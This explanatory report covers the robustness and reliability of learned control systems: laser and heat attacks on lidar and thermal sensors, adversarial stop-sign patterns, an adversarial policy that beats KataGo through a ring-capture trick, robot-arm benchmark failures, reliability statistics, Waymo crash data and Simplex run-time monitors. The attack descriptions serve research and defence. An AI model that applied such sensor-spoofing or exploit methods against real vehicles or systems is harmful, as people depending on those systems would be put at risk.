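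Lidar and thermal cameras can also be attacked. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses. The University of Florida (2022) announced that researchers had used precisely timed lasers to delete part of a lidar's data, creating a blind spot large enough to hide a moving pedestrian. Thermal cameras detect heat, so they work in the dark. University of Florida's *Thermal cameras used in drones and robots can be tricked* (2026) describes three vulnerabilities that let heat sources hide real obstacles or create false ones. Adding another type of sensor can still help, since an attack on one may not affect the other.

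### Whether anyone would attack this way

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argued that researchers who study an attack as a security problem should give at least one realistic case in which someone would want to use it. The stop-sign stickers are hard to justify by this standard, because anyone who can reach the sign could also remove it, cover it or knock it over. Doing so takes no knowledge of machine learning, works on every make of car and does not depend on the light.

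An attacker might use stickers rather than remove a stop sign because stickers are easier to deny. Drivers and road authorities notice a missing sign, whereas stickers can look like ordinary vandalism and leave human drivers unaffected, so a crash might seem to be the car's fault. The umbrella study offers some support. In a survey of 200 people, only 5.9 percent found the attack pattern suspicious, and 78.6 percent saw nothing odd about an umbrella on a dry day. Burbano and colleagues also consider an attacker who shows a message on a removable display and then takes it away. The vehicle's camera recordings could still reveal what happened, if investigators had access to them and knew what to look for.

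Another reply is that these attacks could scale. Thousands of cars can run the same software, so a pattern that fools one could fool all of them, and the attacker could reuse it at many junctions. The written signs did work in scenes that their designers had not used. On production cars, however, the two successful patterns fooled only one model, and only for stop signs. The attacker must also put a physical object at every site, so these attacks spread far less easily than a software virus.

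The argument is stronger in war, where an opponent certainly exists and may capture a drone and study its model. Removing a sign does not help someone defeat a sensor that is searching for them. The umbrella is less convincing as a defence. Xie and colleagues suggest that people could use it against drones that stalk them or carry weapons, but drawing an explosive drone closer could be fatal. Soldiers also have simpler options, such as jamming the drone's radio or shooting it down.

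The objection also matters less for weaknesses that occur without an attacker. Sara Rampazzi, who led the stereo-camera work at the University of Florida, points out that fences and other repeated patterns can cause the same errors by chance. This gives manufacturers a reason to fix the fault even if they think an attack is unlikely.

None of these studies documents a malicious physical attack on a vehicle or drone in service, and all their results come from the researchers' own experiments. Such attacks may still have happened. The researchers did not search crash or police records, and investigators could mistake a successful attack for an ordinary perception failure.

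## Learned policies: weaknesses in systems that act

A policy chooses actions, so its mistakes change what it observes afterwards, whereas a classifier that mislabels one photograph has no effect on the next. If a drone's policy steers too far left, the next camera image comes from a place where the drone should not be. An opponent can exploit this without tampering with the drone's sensors, by acting in ways that lead the policy into situations it handles badly.

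### How small errors compound

Developers often train a policy by behaviour cloning, in which they record an expert doing the task and fit a model to predict the expert's action in each situation. The recordings cover only situations the expert reached. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes how a small mistake can take the policy into a situation that the recordings don't cover, where it is more likely to make further mistakes. Researchers call this compounding error.

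Suppose a policy acts ten times a second and has a 0.1 percent chance of a mistake at each step. The table shows the average number of steps it spends off course if it never recovers and if it recovers five steps after each mistake.

| Length of task | Never recovers | Recovers in five steps |
|---|---|---|
| 100 steps (10 seconds) | 5 | 0.5 |
| 200 steps (20 seconds) | 19 | 1 |
| 1,000 steps (100 seconds) | 368 | 5 |

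If a policy makes a mistake with probability p at each step and never recovers, it spends on average about pH²/2 steps of an H-step task off course, as long as pH is small. Doubling the length of the task therefore nearly quadruples the time off course. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes this squared growth to an "inability to get back on track". If the policy takes k steps to recover, the average is only about pkH steps, which grows in proportion to the length of the task.

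Feedback can let a policy recover from its mistakes. When a car drifts 10 centimetres from the centre of its lane, the next image shows the drift, and a policy that has learned from such images can steer back. A method called DAgger collects this kind of training data. The developer lets the policy do the task, asks an expert for the right action in each situation the policy reached, adds the answers to the training data and trains the policy again. *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) cites a proof that DAgger's error bound grows in proportion to task length if mistakes are recoverable. But in the worst case, asking the expert gives no advantage over behaviour cloning.

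Errors can also grow faster than in the table. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) constructs control tasks in which an error can grow by about 5 percent per step until it reaches a cap. That rate would multiply the error by roughly 120 over 100 steps. The tasks are artificial, but they show why a developer has to test a policy on whole tasks, since a low error rate on recorded situations is compatible with either column of the table.

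### From simulation to reality

Reinforcement learning needs many trials, and the early ones mostly fail, so developers usually run them in simulation. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) defines the reality gap as the mismatch between the simulated and real worlds in appearance, physics and dynamics. For example, if a simulated drone's motors respond instantly but the real ones take 0.03 seconds, a real drone flying at 20 metres per second travels 0.6 metres before it responds. The same delay affects every action, so the errors do not average out as random noise might.

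Developers can measure the real machine and adjust the simulator to match, which engineers call system identification. The main remedy, however, is domain randomization, in which developers train the policy in many versions of the simulation in the hope that the real world falls within their range. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) distinguishes visual randomization, which varies lighting, textures and backgrounds, from dynamics randomization, which varies properties such as mass and friction. *A Simulation Pipeline to Facilitate Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) credits a combination of these techniques for the dexterity of a robotic hand trained to solve a Rubik's cube.

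The protection depends on what the developer thought to vary. If the simulated friction runs from 0.4 to 1.0, a wet floor with friction of 0.2 lies outside the training conditions. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) describes another approach, which trains a second policy to apply disturbances that destabilise the first. This finds harder cases than random variation does, but only among disturbances the simulator can represent.

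### Robot arms under changed conditions

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. Developers commonly test these models on LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as picking up a particular can of soup. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on the original tasks, then retested them with one condition changed at a time. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each of five models completed.

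| Model | Original | Camera | Starting pose | Wording | Lighting | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 25.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 92.5 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 |

Some of these changes were large, with the camera placed twice as far from the scene as it was originally. But in *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), even the mildest kind of camera change, which turned the camera by 2 to 10 degrees without moving it, cut a baseline model's success rate from 91.1 to 45.7 percent.

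The fairly good scores for changed wording are misleading, because the models had learned which movement went with which scene and made little use of the words. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, its success on one of the four groups of tasks hardly changed. Success fell almost to zero when they asked for tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, and models tended to carry out the original task. Moving the target object also lowered their success much more than adding distracting objects, which suggests that they had memorised where the target usually stood.

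Much of the resistance to changed lighting comes from a camera on the robot's wrist, whose close view stays fairly stable. Three models still completed 43 to 67 percent of tasks with the other camera blacked out. *RoboLab* (2026), another simulated benchmark, reports 90 to 100 percent success across lighting changes but found that success often required the wrist camera to stay close to its usual position. Knocking the wrist camera out of position could therefore reduce success more than darkening the room.

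Real hardware can also compensate for a change in the surroundings before it reaches the policy. In *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance* (2026), researchers dimmed the room around a real robot arm and found no measurable effect on four policies. Image brightness fell by only 3 percent on one camera and 19 percent on the other, probably because of automatic exposure. The experiment was small, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a 23-point fall to a 19-point rise, so it does not show that the policies themselves tolerate darkness.

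Fei and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT consistently did worse under combined changes than it would if each change had an independent effect. For example, if one change preserves 80 percent of a model's successes and another preserves 50 percent, independent effects would leave 40 percent when both are applied.

Newer models do much better. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports success rates of 98.2 percent on the original tasks and 87.8 percent across the changed ones, including 96.2 percent with changed starting poses but only 60.9 percent with changed cameras. A model in *RoboSeed* (2026), with no additional training on the changes, fell from 96.75 to 80.03 percent. Another, in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), ranked fourth of fourteen overall but completed only 9.8 percent of tasks with changed cameras.

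Developers can often repair a weakness once they know about it. The cross-view study trained its model on pairs of images of the same situation from different viewpoints, which raised its success rate with changed cameras from 16.8 to 87.2 percent without lowering its ordinary score. But the repair may not carry over to other changes. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations, which raised its success rate from 55.6 to 92.8 percent with changed cameras, but only from 21.7 to 30.3 percent with changed starting poses.

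Other benchmarks still find large drops. In *X2Real* (2026), all four policies tested did worse outside training-like conditions, and one policy's score fell from 53.9 to 34.3 percent. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) reports that models scoring above 90 percent on the original tasks fell to 0.0 percent when the benchmark changed objects, starting states, instructions and surroundings. None of these benchmarks used an opponent who searched for the worst change.

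### How a weak player beat KataGo

KataGo was the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go when researchers attacked it. It learned mainly by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program then searches ahead from the current position. Each "visit" in the search adds a position to the tree of possible continuations. With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

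In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The opponent could only make legal moves. During training, it could run KataGo's network on any position to predict the reply, but had no access to the network's parameters. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

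The first attack led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead under the rules used for computer Go. It worked when KataGo played without search. The researchers blocked it by preventing KataGo from passing when a pass could still change the result, then trained a new opponent against the patched program.

The new opponent exploited a different weakness. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The opponent led KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then surrounded the ring from outside. KataGo had many chances to save the ring but played elsewhere until the opponent captured it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning was typically above 99 percent for most of the game, and often collapsed just one move before the capture.

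The opponent won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. KataGo did better with more search, but the opponent still won 72 percent of 50 games at ten million visits, a setting that takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Training the opponent took about 14 percent as much computing as training KataGo.

This opponent plays Go badly and loses to human amateurs, who would notice the threat to the ring. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from game records and won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving it a nine-stone head start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

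### Three defences and what remained

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. The original attacker then almost stopped winning, but Wang and colleagues trained it further and got its win rate back to 47 percent at 4,096 visits. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others:

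- Practice positions: KataGo's training included more hand-made examples of the ring attack.
- Repeated attack and defence: over nine rounds, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo.
- A new network design: they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly.

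They trained new attackers against each defence.

| Defence | Attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
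| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly let the opponent capture two stones, then found that a rule against repeating positions prevented it from recapturing.

The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker that won 81 percent of games at 512 visits won only 4 percent at 4,096. *Beyond the Board* (2024), the researchers' own summary, reports that the ring attack's win rate against the December 2023 version fell from 65 to 27 percent at 65,536 visits. But attackers still took little computing to train. The one that won 81 percent of games needed less than 5 percent of the computing used to train its target. Training against a known attack usually stopped that attack, as with many defences of image classifiers, but small variations on it still worked. Most of these variations would be no harder for a person to deal with.

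The vision transformer's failure suggests that convolutional networks are not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is, because an opponent with the same blind spot never exploits it. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares a convolutional network with one that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. On positions from 24 of the original attack games, the attack's success rate was 70.44 percent against the convolutional network and 23.91 percent against the mixed one. Both networks had learned from human games, so self-play can't be the only cause, although human games probably contain few such rings either. Ju and colleagues did not train a new attacker against the mixed network, although Tseng and colleagues' results suggest that this is the important test.

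Tseng and colleagues also proposed training against a varied population of opponents. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that such methods made policies for two-player games harder to exploit than training a single player did. But a new opponent trained against each fixed policy eventually won more than half its games.

### Average skill and the worst case

A Go rating describes results against the opponents a player usually meets. Exploitability measures how much the best possible opponent could gain against a fixed policy, compared with the result under perfect play by both sides. If KataGo beat everyone except the one opponent in a thousand who knew the ring attack, it would win 99.9 percent of its games, but that win rate would not predict its results once everyone learned the attack. As with robust accuracy, a better attacker might do more damage than the one tested.

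Engineers can reply that most physical control tasks have no opponent. The gusts an autopilot meets, for example, are not chosen to upset it. If nobody is searching for a weakness, its importance depends on how often ordinary operation leads to it. KataGo's history supports this reply. Enthusiasts and professionals had used the program since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier case of anyone exploiting these weaknesses.

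However, the same history shows that years of ordinary use can leave a serious weakness undiscovered. The robot benchmarks also show that a policy can fail badly without an opponent, for example after someone turns a camera a few degrees. The absence of an opponent is reassuring only if testers know how often such changes occur and have tested the policy under them.

Engineers have already tested learned policies in fighter aircraft. In air combat, the enemy chooses manoeuvres in order to win, and a policy that beat every pilot in its trials could still have a weakness that a less skilled opponent could exploit. Controlling physical movement does not in itself protect a policy from such opponents. Wang and colleagues cite 2020 work by Gleave and others in which trained opponents beat simulated humanoid robots, often by causing only small changes in the robots' actions. Those robots' policies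 were, however, below human level.

An enemy would find it harder to search for a weakness than the Go researchers did. It might have no copy of the policy to train against, and an attacker trained against one policy may do poorly against another. The attacker trained on KataGo won only 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo. A simulated copy of the aircraft would also have its own reality gap. But secrecy is a weak defence. The Go expert also beat Leela Zero, because he understood the weakness and did not have to copy an exact sequence of moves. A pilot who studied recordings of past engagements might likewise learn to exploit a weakness in the aircraft's policy.

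## Reliability: from test accuracy to failures per hour

KataGo's win rate is an average over games, and robust accuracy is an average over test images. Engineers who build safety-critical systems instead need to know reliability, the probability that a system works without a dangerous failure for a stated time in stated conditions. A runway detector may be very likely to work without a dangerous failure during one clear noon approach, but much less likely to do so over a whole winter of approaches.

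*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes several ways to state a reliability requirement. A flight control computer runs continuously, so engineers limit its failures per hour. An emergency shutdown system in a nuclear plant acts only when something else has gone wrong, so they limit its probability of failing each time it is needed. Flight controls are most likely to fail dangerously at take-off and landing, so a limit per flight may suit them better than one per hour.

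### Why accuracy does not give a failure rate

Suppose a detector labels 99.9 percent of video frames correctly and receives 30 frames a second. That is 108,000 frames an hour, so it makes about 108 errors an hour. If the vehicle ignores single errors and fails dangerously only when three frames in a row are wrong, the danger depends on how the errors are spread:

- If the errors are independent, the chance that three given frames in a row are all wrong is 0.001³, or 10⁻⁹. With about 108,000 such triplets an hour, the vehicle fails dangerously about once in 9,300 hours.
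- If the errors come in runs of 27 frames, for example when low sun hits the camera, the 108 errors make four runs, and the vehicle fails dangerously four times an hour.

The accuracy is the same in both cases, but the failure rates differ by a factor of about 37,000. Real errors tend to cluster because consecutive frames look alike. The surrounding software also affects the failure rate. In the Tempe crash, it discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions whenever her label changed.

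The calculation can also start from the required failure rate. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a program that receives K inputs an hour and fails if it gets any of them wrong. If it gets each input wrong with probability p, its chance of failing within t hours is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷᵗ ≈ Ktp.

A flight control program that receives ten inputs a second handles 360,000 in a ten-hour flight. Its chance of failure stays below 10⁻⁹ per flight only if p, the chance of failure on each input, is below about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. A vision system that tolerates isolated errors could meet the same target with a much larger p, but its designers would have to know how the errors cluster.

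### The rule of three

Testers can avoid the conversion by running the whole system and counting failures. If it fails with probability p in each hour, its chance of surviving n hours is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95 percent confidence, the tester chooses n so that a system this bad would pass only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The top is about −3, and for small p the bottom is about −p, so

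n ≈ 3/p.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It works for any unit, so 300 landings without a failure show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one landing in 100 fails.

| Failure rate to rule out, per hour | Failure-free hours needed | One system running non-stop | 100 systems running non-stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months | 30 hours |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 4 months |
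| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 3,400 years |

The last row corresponds to aviation's limit for a catastrophic failure condition. A system whose true failure rate was exactly at that limit, 10⁻⁹ per hour, would have only a 5 percent chance of completing the test's three billion hours without a failure. A system with a tenth of that failure rate would still fail at least once in about a quarter of such tests.

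The limit itself is reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that, at a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. However, that calculation implies that the fleet would fly only about 100 million hours before retiring, about a thirtieth of the hours needed to confirm the rate.

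### The argument that testing is not enough

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, and Littlewood and Strigini both argued in 1993 that tests cannot establish such low rates for software. Their reasoning has five premises:

1. Some functions need failure rates of about 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ per hour.
2. Probability can describe how often software fails, even though its faults are permanent.
3. A test without failures supports only a claim in proportion to its length.
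4. Nobody can test for long enough before the system enters service.
5. Other evidence does not make up the difference.

If all five hold, nobody can know before the software enters service that it is reliable enough, even if it is. US telephone switches reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990, but the evidence for this came from long use of many copies.

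In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, their review of the debate 20 years on, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) suggest that society could accept a higher failure rate for some systems early in their life. They call this a political decision about acceptable risk. Engineers can also design the surrounding system so that its safety depends less on the software. However, Littlewood and Strigini saw requirements becoming stricter. The protection system for a proposed British nuclear reactor had to fail no more than once in a billion demands, a limit 100 times stricter than the one for a reactor 20 years earlier.

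Butler and Finelli argue that even a permanent software fault causes failures at unpredictable times, because inputs arrive unpredictably. This is their answer to engineers who refuse to assign probabilities to design faults on the grounds that software does not wear out. The argument applies equally to a trained network that always mislabels certain images. The failure rate therefore depends on the surroundings as well as the network, and a detector's rate may differ between summer and winter.

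**Test length and prior evidence.** Littlewood and Strigini ask what an observer with no prior opinion should believe after t₀ hours without a failure. The probability of surviving another t hours is

t₀/(t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, that gives a 50 percent chance of surviving another 1,000 hours and a 0.1 percent chance of surviving another million. Good prior evidence can raise these figures, but then they depend mostly on that evidence and not on the test. In one of their examples, an engineer who wants a median time to failure of a million hours, but is prepared to test for only a thousand, must essentially believe the million-hour figure before the test begins.

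A developer's track record is unlikely to justify such a belief. If a method has succeeded in all n of its past projects, an observer who started with no opinion should put the next project's probability of success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten still leave a 1 in 12 chance that the next system falls short, even if the projects are very similar.

Strong evidence that a program is perfect, meaning that it has no faults, is a more promising kind of prior evidence. A perfect program never fails, however long it runs, so this evidence could support a reliability claim that no feasible test could. The argument doesn't apply to most image classifiers, because they make errors on their own test sets. It might apply to a small controller if a verifier had proved that it behaves correctly for every possible input, although the proof would still depend on the specification and the model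 of the vehicle.

**Accelerated simulation.** Testers can run software faster than real time. Butler and Finelli calculated that if each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives one input a day needs about 1.3 years of testing to reach a target of 10⁻⁹ per ten hours. A flight control system that receives ten inputs a second would need more than a million years.

Computers have since become much faster and cheaper. Ten thousand simulators, each running 1,000 times faster than real time, would simulate three billion hours in less than two weeks. Littlewood and Strigini accepted in 2011 that very long simulated tests had become feasible, but pointed out that the main doubt then concerns the test equipment and the method for judging whether each result is correct.

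Testing a learned model in simulation also raises doubts about whether the simulator is realistic enough. If a particular kind of glare occurs once in a million flight hours and the detector fails in a tenth of those cases, the glare alone causes 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, 100 times the limit. If the simulator cannot produce this glare, no amount of simulation will reveal the problem.

Statistical certification also requires a very large number of samples when the acceptable failure rate is very low. Levy and Perl propose having a regulator set an acceptable failure probability and then using a tool called gRoMA to estimate the model's average failure rate from sampled inputs. gRoMA bounds the sampling error with Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages, which requires about 1.8/m² samples to keep the error below m with 95 percent confidence. For m = 10⁻⁹, that is nearly 2 × 10¹⁸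 samples, about 600 million times as many as the rule of three requires.

Developers can try to predict reliability from how quickly failures become rarer as they fix faults. In a command and control system described by Littlewood and Strigini, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause the most frequent failures appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them helps less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

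These predictions also assume that repairs do not introduce new faults. This assumption is especially doubtful when the repair is retraining a neural network, because retraining can change the network's answers to inputs unrelated to the original failure. The differences between D'Amour and colleagues' retrained copies suggest that this can happen.

Separate teams can write three programs for the same task and use the majority output. If each program is wrong once in a million runs and their errors are independent, two or more will be wrong on the same run about three times in a trillion. At one run a second, this gives about 10⁻⁸ failures an hour. Butler and Finelli show that without independence, the rate could be as high as 10⁻² an hour.

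Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason is that some inputs are hard for everyone, and this probably applies to networks trained on similar data too. Measuring a very low rate of joint failure directly takes about as long as testing the whole system.

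### Ordinary software has the same limit

None of these premises is specific to machine learning. Littlewood and Strigini quote DO-178, the aviation software guidelines, as stating that methods for estimating the probability of software errors did not give results reliable enough for certification. The guidelines therefore set no numerical requirement for software errors and rely on disciplined development. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level but notes that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

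A supporter of learned components could reasonably ask why they should meet a standard of proof that ordinary flight software does not. That software has a good record, and Levy and Perl report that no commercial aircraft crash has been attributed to a failure of software developed and certified under DO-178. Their claim depends on what counts as a software failure, since a program can follow a flawed specification exactly and still contribute to a crash.

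The better reason for treating ordinary software and neural networks differently is that they differ in what evidence is available besides testing. Reviewers can trace each part of ordinary code to a written requirement, but they cannot do this with a network's parameters. Even for ordinary software, however, Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that the industry still had little hard evidence of how well its recommended practices worked.

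They also deny having set a fixed limit on what engineers can demonstrate, although others often credit them with figures such as 10⁻⁴ failures per demand. The limit depends on the system and the available evidence, and road vehicles show how much it can vary.

### How far a driverless car must drive

The usual benchmark for a driverless car is the human driver. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives the US rate used by RAND, a research organisation, as 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The rule of three gives

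3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) explains that driving this far without a death would show with 95 percent confidence that a car was at least as safe as the average human driver by this measure.

The distance is achievable because the death rate for human drivers is high by aviation standards. At an average of 30 mph, it is about 3 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, roughly 300 times the aviation limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. The comparison is loose because the road figure covers deaths from all causes, while the aviation limit covers one failure condition.

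A fleet of 100 test cars averaging 25 mph day and night would need about 12.5 years to drive 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock, who give this figure in the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence before release. Some other comparisons they considered would take hundreds of billions of miles.

Commercial fleets have shortened the timescale. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, about 51 million of them from April through June. At that pace, its cars cover 275 million miles in about 16 months. Driving on public roads can therefore provide the evidence, but the public has to share those roads with the cars while they collect it.

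The calculation also assumes that the system and the way people use it stay the same, a point by Strigini that Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Driverless cars receive regular software updates, and one update led Waymo's cars to pass stopped school buses. Miles driven before an update are still useful evidence about the new version, but they can't reveal a fault that the update introduced.

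### Waymo's crash record

Waymo reports that through June 2026 its cars had 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or 841 fewer, and 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. The table gives the detailed rates through March, when the cars had driven 220.6 million miles.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
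|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.91 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.23 | 94% |

Waymo counts its own crashes, regardless of fault, from reports that US law requires it to file. The human benchmark comes from police records and mileage estimates for the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo weights the benchmark towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 73 percent instead of 82, so most of the reduction does not depend on it.

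Other differences are harder to remove. Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day with the mileage data available, although crashes are more common late at night. Its cars also sometimes drive empty, so there is nobody inside to be hurt. Waymo replies that it also counts injuries to people outside its cars, and that crashes that set off an airbag, which do not depend on passengers, fell by a similar amount. Analysts object that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026).

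In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) separately compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in the same places, using data from 2021 to 2024. It excluded duplicate reports and incidents too minor for a person to report to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 remaining crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers. Their injury crash rate was 81 percent lower.

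The advantage varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix and 35 percent lower in San Francisco, but 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The researchers had to judge which crashes a reasonable person would report, and they relied on mileage data that Waymo provides voluntarily. Other companies do not publish theirs, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. IIHS concludes that the federal reporting system is not good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion.

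Both analyses support the claim that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the city streets where they operate. The analyses describe the whole vehicle, including its sensors, conventional software and remote assistance, so they do not give a failure rate for any learned component. Waymo also pools results from many software versions, and the average could hide a recent change for the worse.

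The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant comparison. Passing RAND's threshold of 275 million miles would not automatically change this, because RAND's calculation assumes no deaths and uses an average that includes rural roads and freeways. At that average rate, human drivers would have about three deaths in 271 million miles. A fleet with the same rate would have one death or none about 20 percent of the time by chance.

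A percentage reduction in crashes can mislead when few crashes were expected. Waymo lists a 100 percent reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, but it estimates that typical drivers would have had only about 1.2 such crashes over the same 5.4 million miles (Waymo, 2026). At that rate, typical drivers would have no serious crashes over that distance about 30 percent of the time.

Waymo also offers indirect evidence from simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but the simulations cover only crashes that human drivers had, and a driverless car might cause kinds of fatal crashes that people do not.

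### Two thresholds for general-purpose AI

Tests of general-purpose AI models are usually meant to show what a model can do, and their success thresholds are far lower than those for safety-critical systems. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports a task length of at least 16 hours at a 50 percent success rate for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, and about 3 hours at 80 percent. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

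Requiring 80 percent success instead of 50 therefore shortens the tasks the model can handle by a factor of at least five, and it still fails one in five of them. If those failures were spread evenly over three hours of work, the rate would be about 0.07 an hour, some 70 million times the aviation figure. The comparison is rough because METR counts hours of human work and most failed tasks would hurt nobody. A user can also often check the result and try again, which may not be possible for an aircraft a few metres above the runway.

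A higher threshold would also need a much larger test. By the rule of three, a model would have to complete 300 representative tasks in a row to show a failure rate below 1 percent, and three million to show a rate below one in a million.

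## Run-time assurance: building a safe system around a fallible model

No feasible test can confirm a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, so some engineers design systems that stay safe when the learned component fails. In run-time assurance, a trusted monitor checks the learned component during operation and switches control to a simpler backup when a safety limit is near. Engineers must then show that the monitor and the backup work, which can be much easier than showing that a neural network does.

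### The Simplex design

The best-known form is the Simplex architecture. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to let engineers test new controllers on safety-critical systems and update control software while the system was running. It works as follows:

1. The learned controller proposes an action, such as lowering the aircraft's nose.
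2. The monitor predicts the state that this action would lead to.
3. The monitor checks whether the backup, a simple controller that engineers have verified, could still keep the vehicle safe from that state.
4. If it could, the switch passes the proposed action on. If not, the backup takes over.

The check has to look ahead because a vehicle can be within its limits but no longer able to avoid breaking them. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car heading for a wall two feet away at 100 mph. The car has not hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. The paper defines the safe set as the states from which a given controller, here the backup, can keep the vehicle within its limits for all future time.

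If the vehicle starts in the safe set and the monitor accepts only actions that keep it there, the backup can always recover. This holds whatever the learned controller does, even if an attacker has fooled it, as long as the monitor has correct information about the vehicle's state.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the backup does not have to do the learned controller's job. For example, a learned controller might fly a complicated route while the backup can only level the wings and climb.

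### An altitude floor

Suppose an aircraft must stay above 300 metres. Its backup takes one second to respond, then reduces the descent rate by 5 metres per second every second. From a descent rate of v metres per second, the aircraft loses

v + v²/(2 × 5) metres

before it levels off. The last column of the table adds this loss to the 300-metre floor.

| Descent rate | Lost during the delay | Lost while levelling off | Lowest height for switching |
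|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 10 m | 10 m | 320 m |
| 20 m/s | 20 m | 40 m | 360 m |
| 50 m/s | 50 m | 250 m | 600 m |
| 100 m/s | 100 m | 1,000 m | 1,400 m |

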